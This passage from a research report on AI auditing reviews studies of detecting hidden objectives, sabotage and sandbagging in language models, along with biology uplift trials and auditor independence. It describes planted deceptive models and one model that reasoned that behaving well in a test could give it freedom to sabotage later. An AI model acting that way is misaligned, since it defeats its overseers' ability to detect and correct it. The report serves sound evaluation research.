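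| Tools | Caught at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the original and adapted models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Reading the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, with ten audits combined by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Both, plus summaries of the data, tailored tests and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

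Questioning alone flagged benign adaptations about as often as harmful ones. If the probability of a fault is 20% beforehand, the formula given earlier therefore keeps it at about 20% after a clean result from questioning alone. It falls to about 10% after a clean result from the full set of tools at a 1% false positive rate.

However, the false positive rates are rough. Each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of benign adaptations, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. In the bottom row, allowing one false alarm raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. The audits also covered just five adaptations, and the researchers set the alarm threshold using the same audits they were scoring.

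### Reading the training data

In the study by Egler and colleagues, the training data was the most useful single source of information. The agent read it to learn what to look for, and could then question the model about what it found. Summaries of the whole data set helped the agent catch an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, since an agent that read only a few examples would probably have missed the harmful ones.

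Anthropic likewise found that searching the training data by meaning was one of the keys to winning the original game. The invented documents in that game described the biases openly, so finding the right ones came close to finding the answer.

Both results are indirect evidence about a frontier audit. A customer's training set may be small enough for software to summarise in full, but a frontier developer trains on a large part of the public internet. An objective that arises by accident may also not be described in any document. Auditors might still find its cause, such as a flawed scoring rule, but neither study tested that.

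### Examining the internals

The best-known tool for examining a model's internals is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activity into thousands of features that people can often link to a topic. An activation oracle is a second AI model that describes this activity in words. With steering, auditors change the activity directly, for instance to push the model towards honesty.

*AuditBench* included five tools of this kind. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%. On the half of the collection with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% over the whole collection. Models steered this way often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time following them up.

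One model in the collection was biased against laws that regulate AI. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI policy. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs when a second AI model wrote varied prompts for it, a technique that requires no access to the model's internals.

In another case, the sparse autoencoder picked up features about programming competitions in a model that faked its solutions to impossible problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that a tool can find the right evidence and still fail to improve the audit. A developer that says its tool "surfaced" a planted objective should therefore also report how often auditors who didn't know the answer named that objective.

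In the original game, by contrast, Anthropic's agent depended on tools for inspecting the model's internals to win. Those tools included a sparse autoencoder trained for the audited model, whereas *AuditBench* used a general one for Llama. The two studies also used different investigating agents and planted faults, so they don't directly contradict each other.

### Retraining the model to expose a habit

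In a newer technique, auditors train the model a little further and watch how quickly it changes. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small share of its adjustable numbers to change. If the model already has a tendency towards the behaviour, it should pick it up under this restriction. They measure the effect as a ratio:

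score after training with a few adjustable numbers / score after training with all of them

The researchers first made five pairs of small models, in which one model had a hidden behaviour and the other didn't. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers from each model, failed to distinguish the models within the pairs. Limited retraining distinguished them in all five pairs when it changed 5% of the adjustable numbers. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary version, although the researchers had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

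The researchers then tried the method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. One was the open model Qwen3.6-35B's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. At 5%, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others, angry outbursts and advice to take hard drugs. An earlier large search of prompts had found the false claims about code but neither of the other two.

Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the method's error rates. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, so an auditor can use it only to test an existing suspicion. The share of numbers that worked best was 3% to 10% for most of the small models, but distinguishing a distress-prone version of Google's Gemma from two other models took 15% to 25%. An auditor would have to choose the share, and the ratio that counts as an alarm, before knowing whether the model has the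 suspected behaviour.

Auditors can also try to train a model to report its own habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that researchers train on many models with known behaviours to make each model describe its own. They then attach it to models left out of the training. Anthropic reports that the add-on also works on models altered in very different ways. But a false description could seem as confident as a true one, so auditors would need to know how often the add-on makes a sound model report a behaviour it does not have.

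### A blind test of a whole audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor, a researcher who usually plays this role in Anthropic's audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

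He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% interval runs from 29% to 100% for sensitivity and from 0% to 84% for the false positive rate.

The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which all the models, including the benign ones, behaved somewhat badly. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent could have caught all three without the researcher's help if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

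The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and all of them sometimes did obvious damage. A model that deliberately made its work slightly worse would be much harder to catch, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents investigate that kind of sabotage effectively.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. It found that extra training could reveal hidden ability but sometimes improved benign models too, so a jump in performance is weak evidence that a model was holding back. Questioning alone was not enough to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose.

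### From planted faults to real ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, and real ones could be easier or harder to find. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short burst of training on a single theme. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this changes a small and readable part of the model's internals. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely, which would make it harder to find, especially with tools that examine internals. However, researchers often train their models not to confess, and many models with real faults have had no such training, which could make those faults easier to find.

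How researchers plant a fault also affects the result of an audit. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault is more like a real one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining models' behaviour, also tests on planted behaviours and acknowledges that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with these will help with natural ones.

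Some techniques have found faults that researchers did not plant. Anthropic's agents found unexpected behaviour in Claude 4, and limited retraining recovered the false claims about running code. These findings show that the techniques can work outside artificial cases but, like the results of past audits, they don't establish what share of faults the techniques detect.

A model may also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. In one of the sabotage experiments, a model considered in its written reasoning whether the situation was real or a test, and noted that behaving well in a test might give it more freedom to sabotage later. The auditors could read this reasoning, but a model that didn't write it down might have passed.

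Anthropic has tried to make its test conversations more realistic, and in March 2026 it described a way to measure how easily they can be told apart from real use. Realism is a surrogate measure, as bone density is for fractures. More realistic tests should help auditors find more faults, but only a planted-fault test can show whether they do.

### Labels for each technique

None of these techniques qualifies as empirically validated. Most are partially supported, but their results differ so much that an audit report should include the measured error rates beside the label.

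| Technique | Label | Experiment that would raise the label |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Partially supported | Outsiders repeat *AuditBench* with sound models mixed in and count false accusations |
| Reading the training data | Partially supported | Outside auditors search frontier-sized data sets, some with a planted cause and some without |
| Examining the internals | Partially supported, with mixed results | Teams audit the same blind set of large models with and without these tools |
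| Limited retraining | Partially supported | Outsiders fix the settings in advance, then test many behaviours on sound and faulty models |
| Training the model to report its habits | Partially supported | Outsiders try it on sound models and on kinds of behaviour absent from its training |
| Human review of automated tests, for open sabotage | Partially supported | Several independent auditors judge many more models |
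| Human review of automated tests, for sabotage that looks like honest error | Heuristic | Any planted-fault test of this kind would be a start |

To reach the top label, a technique would need tests on far more faults and sound models. If its true sensitivity is about 75%, researchers need roughly 72 different faults to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 5%, they need to test 59 sound models and get no false alarms. Training one of Kane and colleagues' small models took about two hours on a single chip, so tests of this size are affordable for small models. Tests on frontier models would cost much more, and only the models' developers could easily run them.

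Researchers could reduce the problem of artificial faults by using real ones discovered after a model's release. They could give auditors the original model, mixed with versions the developer has since repaired, and see who finds the fault. The auditors would have to be people or AI models that had not read about the fault.

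## Capability tests, elicitation and trials with people

Many safety claims are about what people could do with a model's help, whereas auditors searching for hidden objectives study what the model is inclined to do. Suppose a developer claims that its newest model gives novices little help with a dangerous biological task. To check this, an auditor can pick a test, try to bring out the model's full ability and score its answers. Another check is an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model.

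### Choosing a test

The auditor might start with a benchmark of virology troubleshooting questions. The score measures how many the model can answer. It indicates how much the model would help a novice only if the benchmark has construct validity for that purpose.

Psychologists developed the idea of test validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, content validity if it covers all the important parts of an ability, and predictive validity if its scores predict later performance. A virology quiz looks like a reasonable test of dangerous knowledge, but it leaves out skill with laboratory equipment. Only a comparison with results from a real laboratory can show whether its scores predict performance there.

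Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, taken from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Includes a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
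| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About one benchmark in eight took all its tasks from data that was easy to get, which can distort scores in ways that are hard to notice. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

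The percentages are approximate. When reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, and an auditor of dangerous biology may well depend on those.

Some newer benchmarks are closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the charts and images in scientific papers may hide how ambiguous real results are. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and had AI agents choose the next step, given only the information the laboratory had at the time. The best two models met about 41% of the grading criteria. Both benchmarks have better content validity than a quiz, but they test a model working alone,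 so neither shows what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the auditor failed to bring it out. In *LabBench*, agents rarely chose the right next experiment unaided, but Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that they had the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that evaluators who elicit poorly will underestimate what models can do.

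Rewording the prompt is the easiest method of elicitation. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared plain questions with two kinds of structured prompt on 100 problems. The structured prompts raised the score of GPT-4o mini, a small model, by 5 and 7 percentage points. With so few problems, chance could account for much of the difference, and the benefit may not carry over to more capable models.

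Tools and scaffolding seem to matter more. Scaffolding is software that lets a model plan, act and check its work over many steps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses public results on a programming benchmark to estimate that a model keeps about 53% of its score with weaker scaffolding and 69% without tools. These figures are rough because each comparison also switched models, which may account for part of the drop.

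If an auditor gets nine settings slightly wrong and each mistake lowers the score by 10%, the model scores only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what it could. This assumes the losses are independent. In practice, a good choice of one setting can partly make up for a poor choice of another.

The best recent evidence concerns how much computation a model is allowed. A model that reasons step by step produces tokens (words or pieces of words), and evaluators usually cap how many it may use. UK AISI ran a hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it until the evaluators allowed at least 30 million tokens. An auditor who set a lower cap would have concluded that none of the models could do it.

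*Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The researchers allowed more tokens, condensed the earlier parts of long sessions so the models could continue, and let them submit more than one answer. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, and newer models reached higher scores when the budget was large. A token cap that was adequate for last year's model may understate the ability of this year's. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports increases in success rates of up to 25 percent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large budgets to measure the hacking ability of recent models.

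Repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of at least one success, even if the model gets no better at each attempt. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But this helps users only if they can tell which attempt worked. A hacker often finds out at once, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days for a result and not know why an attempt failed. Large gains from repeated attempts on hacking tasks are therefore only indirect evidence about biology.

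Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task. A higher score afterwards may reflect only what the model learned from that training, not what it could already do, as in the sandbagging study described earlier. This matters less for a claim about misuse when attackers could do the same training themselves, as they can with a model whose weights anyone can download.

To test a claim that novices cannot get useful answers from a model, an auditor can have experts elicit its full ability, which gives a ceiling on what novices could get. If skilled evaluators with generous budgets cannot get useful answers, novices are unlikely to. If the evaluators succeed, the claim could still be true, because novices may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. The auditor then needs evidence from novices.

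### Scoring long answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a plan for an experiment needs a judge who understands it. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with human experts on four benchmarks, two of them in biology. It measured the average gap between a grader's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scoring scale.

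GPT-4.1 graded 48 long answers about biology that three biologists with doctorates had also scored. Its average error was 12.0% (95% interval 8.6% to 16.3%), compared with 18.7% for three people without biology training. Once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. When GPT-4.1 graded a test in which AI agents carried out a practical biology task on a computer, its error was 3.8%.

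The same model can also grade very badly. On HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful answers, GPT-4.1 had an error rate of 9.8% with the original grading instructions. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers had an AI model rewrite the instructions in more detail, and to 46.9% when they optimised the prompt with software. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and material. This supports the international network's advice to check automated scoring against human judgements on every evaluation, and Li and colleagues' use of the status "scorer unvalidated" in their six-check gate.

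The direction of grading errors matters too. If the errors are random, an average error of 12 percentage points per answer shifts the mean score of 48 answers by only about 2 points. If the grader is always too generous, the mean is 12 points too high, which could put a model on the wrong side of a danger threshold.

All 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model. A grader may find it harder to spot mistakes in fluent answers from a frontier model, so the 12% may not hold there. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework from July 2025 for assessing automated graders during an evaluation, which would let auditors measure the error on the answers they have.

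### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial directly tests what people do with an AI model's answers, which even a perfect benchmark score doesn't show. Researchers randomly choose which participants get access to the model, as they would assign a treatment in a randomised medical trial. A control group attempts the same task without the model, because some people would succeed anyway. The researchers decide in advance which outcome counts as success.

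*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 sessions of four hours, a fully equipped laboratory and no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The control group of 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

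The main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did no better on the main outcome, but so few people succeeded that the interval is very wide. The control group's success rate was 6.6%, and the interval includes both a fall to under 2% and a rise to about 17%. The estimate in the last row is more precise because it pools all the tasks, but Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Other results also suggest modest help. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the control group, and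 the AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

The formula for clean results from the beginning of this report shows how much the main result should reassure anyone. A trial's power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size, corresponds to the sensitivity s. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling. The false positive rate f was about 5%. For someone who began at even odds that AI doubled the odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect, a result that is not significant leaves this probability:

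(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

For a tripling, the same calculation gives about 22%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The AI group also had a slightly lower success rate, so the trial is a little more reassuring than they suggest.

### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

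OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article by one of the trial's organisers for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). Anyone who took that score as a measure of how much o3 would help novices would have expected the trial to show a clear benefit.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict a trial's result before it came out. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% for the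 control group and 40% for the AI group. The samples were small, so the ranking of the three kinds of forecaster is uncertain, but all three made the same error. An auditor who relies on experts to turn a benchmark score into a risk estimate could make it too.

A study of novices working only on computers got a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave eight benchmarks to two groups of novices, 10 from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Models can evidently help novices answer questions, but that is only a surrogate for laboratory success.

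One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, skill people acquire only by practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text. Another explanation is that novices were poor at eliciting the models' capabilities. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it is not clear that more use alone would have helped.

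A third explanation is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, analysed participants' conversations and notebooks. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a planning step right, one that requires no manual skill. Many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began the laboratory part with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the practical work was 41% rather than 21% (12 of 56).

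The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since the people who planned correctly could also have been better at practical work. Still, the reanalysis weakens the view that the need for manual skill alone protects against misuse. Better models can easily give better advice, even though they cannot supply manual skill directly.

### Threats to the validity of a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four concern kinds of validity, and the fifth requires researchers to publish enough for others to check and repeat the work. Hong and colleagues did well on the fifth because they registered their plans in advance and fixed the analysis before they knew who was in which group. Readers can use the other four to judge how far to trust the result.

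Construct validity applies to a trial's outcome as well as to a benchmark. The participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. The tasks therefore cover only part of the developer's claim.

Internal validity is the assurance that the AI model caused any difference between the groups. The main threat is contamination, in which people in the control group use AI anyway. In this trial, four of the 76 admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusion. The guidelines also advise researchers to keep the same version of the model throughout. The AI group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and to another new model 11 days later, so the result applies to a changing set of models.

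External validity is whether the result applies to other people and settings. Most participants were undergraduates, all worked near Boston, and none could study after hours. A determined attacker might work for longer or with a team, but would also have to find equipment. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

The last threat is a sample too small to support the conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the real rates were far lower. The number of people needed in each group to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is roughly:

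n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs about 320 people per group, four times as many as this one had. The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 540. This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so a trial several times larger would be a major undertaking. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by choosing tasks that more novices can finish, or by using progress through the steps as the main outcome, though partial progress is a less direct measure of the harm people worry about.

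### How the evidence ages

Even a large and careful trial measures only the models that its participants used. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that models made in the 2025 trial, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The trial's result may therefore be weak evidence of how the 2026 models affect novices.

Gringras and Salahshoor studied how common outdated evidence is. They found 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the tested models with the best publicly available model at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude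 Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of this gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave a testing date, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the rest. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either more careful authors test newer models or the estimated dates make the gap look bigger. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model.

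The bigger problem for an auditor is how papers describe their results. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. A reader of the others can't tell whether a poor result reflects an old model, weak elicitation or a real limit.

Some parts of a trial go out of date sooner than others. The control group's 6.6% doesn't depend on any AI model, so it remains a useful baseline for similar novices and tasks. The AI group's 5.2% goes out of date as soon as a model gives better advice. Lessons about method, such as how to blind the assessors or how many people to recruit, stay useful much longer than either figure.

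METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every new model. Four frontier models came out during the 2025 trial, so a separate trial for each release is unrealistic. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a developer cannot take back model weights it has released for download.

Auditors could also run a cheaper check between trials by giving a new model the questions that novices asked in the last trial and having experts compare its advice with the old models' advice. If the new model gets important steps right that the old ones got wrong, the audit should stop citing the trial as evidence that models give novices little help until someone repeats it. This comparison cannot measure how much more successful novices would be with the new model.

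### Labels for each step

Evidence that a step measures something reliably must be kept separate from evidence that it predicts harm. The best available study on predicting harm is again by Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. For an imagined future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. These answers show that forecasters consider uplift trials relevant to the risk, but nobody can use real outbreaks to check how strongly trial results are linked to it.

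| Step | As a measurement | As a predictor of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of biological knowledge | Partially supported: about half of benchmarks offer evidence of validity | Heuristic: high scores came with no clear benefit in the one large trial |
| Elicitation by prompts | Partially supported: small gains in a small sample | Heuristic: novices may not use the same prompts |
| Elicitation by tools and scaffolding | Partially supported: large gains, but the comparisons also changed the model | Heuristic: the figures come from programming |
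| Elicitation by more computation | Partially supported: gains across several models and fields | Heuristic: the clearest examples come from hacking |
| Elicitation by fine-tuning | Partially supported: it can reveal hidden ability but may also teach new ability | Heuristic: depends on whether attackers can train the model |
| Automated grading | Partially supported: close to experts in some set-ups, far off in others | Heuristic: no better than the test it scores |
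| Uplift trial | Partially supported: a sound design, but a wide interval and older models | Heuristic: the link to outbreaks rests on forecasts |

The labels for measurement could rise fairly soon. Outside teams could repeat the elicitation experiments on biology tasks that experts know the model can do, and count how often each method gets the model to do them. Raising the label for uplift trials would require a second group to run a larger trial with current models. The labels for predicting harm will be harder to raise, because the harm is rare and nobody can run an experiment on it. Researchers can still test the steps that lead up to harm, for example by checking whether novices succeed more often in the laboratory with models that score higher on benchmarks of advice to novices.

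## Auditor independence and whether audits change behaviour

Even a well-tested audit procedure protects nobody if the auditor softens a bad result or the company ignores it. Nobody has run an experiment on either problem in AI auditing, but researchers have run experiments in other industries, including one large randomised trial.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, retells the history of rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to grade packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Packages of risky mortgages got top grades, investors relied on those grades, and the packages lost their value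 when the housing market collapsed.

AI developers also choose most of their evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations themselves, and they help to fund some of the outside organisations that did the rest. The Illinois law only partly removes this conflict of interest, because an auditor who owns no shares in the developer may still want next year's contract. The law bars financial interests between auditor and developer, but according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the developer must "annually retain a third party".

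An auditor under this pressure can narrow the question or choose a gentler test without lying outright. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the same auditor had visited before. These are only correlations. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a factory may have fixed its problems after the earlier visit.

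### Remedies proposed for AI

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a shared fund. An administrator independent of developers and auditors would assign a qualified auditor to each job and pay them from the fund. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat audits that neither the developer nor the original auditor could veto. Auditors could not sell advice to the companies they audit.

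A separate body would decide who qualifies as an auditor. California took a step towards this in September 2026 with SB 813, a law that lets organisations earn an official designation if they show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers don't have to use these organisations. Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would go further and have licensed organisations assess frontier developers or their models twice a year. But an accrediting body can check degrees and conflicts of interest more easily than skill, because few audit methods have known error rates. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding test cases in auditors' ordinary work, as the Houston forensic laboratory does with its firearms examiners.

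The same body would audit the auditors by re-examining a random sample of finished audits, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. Auditors with serious or repeated failings would get no new work.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that individual evaluators rotate between developers and observe a cooling-off period before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or with one of its competitors. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and accounting firms have similar rules, which shows that such rules are workable but not that they make reports more accurate. Rotation would also use up experts' time in a field that has few experts, since every new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

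### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. Under the original system the factory chose and paid the auditor.

That system had several of the safeguards now proposed for AI. The board recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the board did little to check the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

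Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. Chance decided which 233 plants got the new system and which 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
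2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

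Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figures also give a rough sensitivity for each system. Under the old one, 44.3% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors wrongly passed at least 28.8% of all readings, so they caught at most 35% of violations. Under the new one, they caught at most 86%. These are upper bounds because each false alarm would hide one extra miss.

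In the old system, many auditors seem to have simply written down a number just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

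Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system strongly influenced the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

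The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board seldom imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants only slightly over the limit, but used them much more often against plants at ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to lead to a harsh penalty.

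Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They expected the parts to depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them. Back-checks would achieve less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. Only the accuracy bonus has separate evidence. When it began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, but something else could have changed at the same time.

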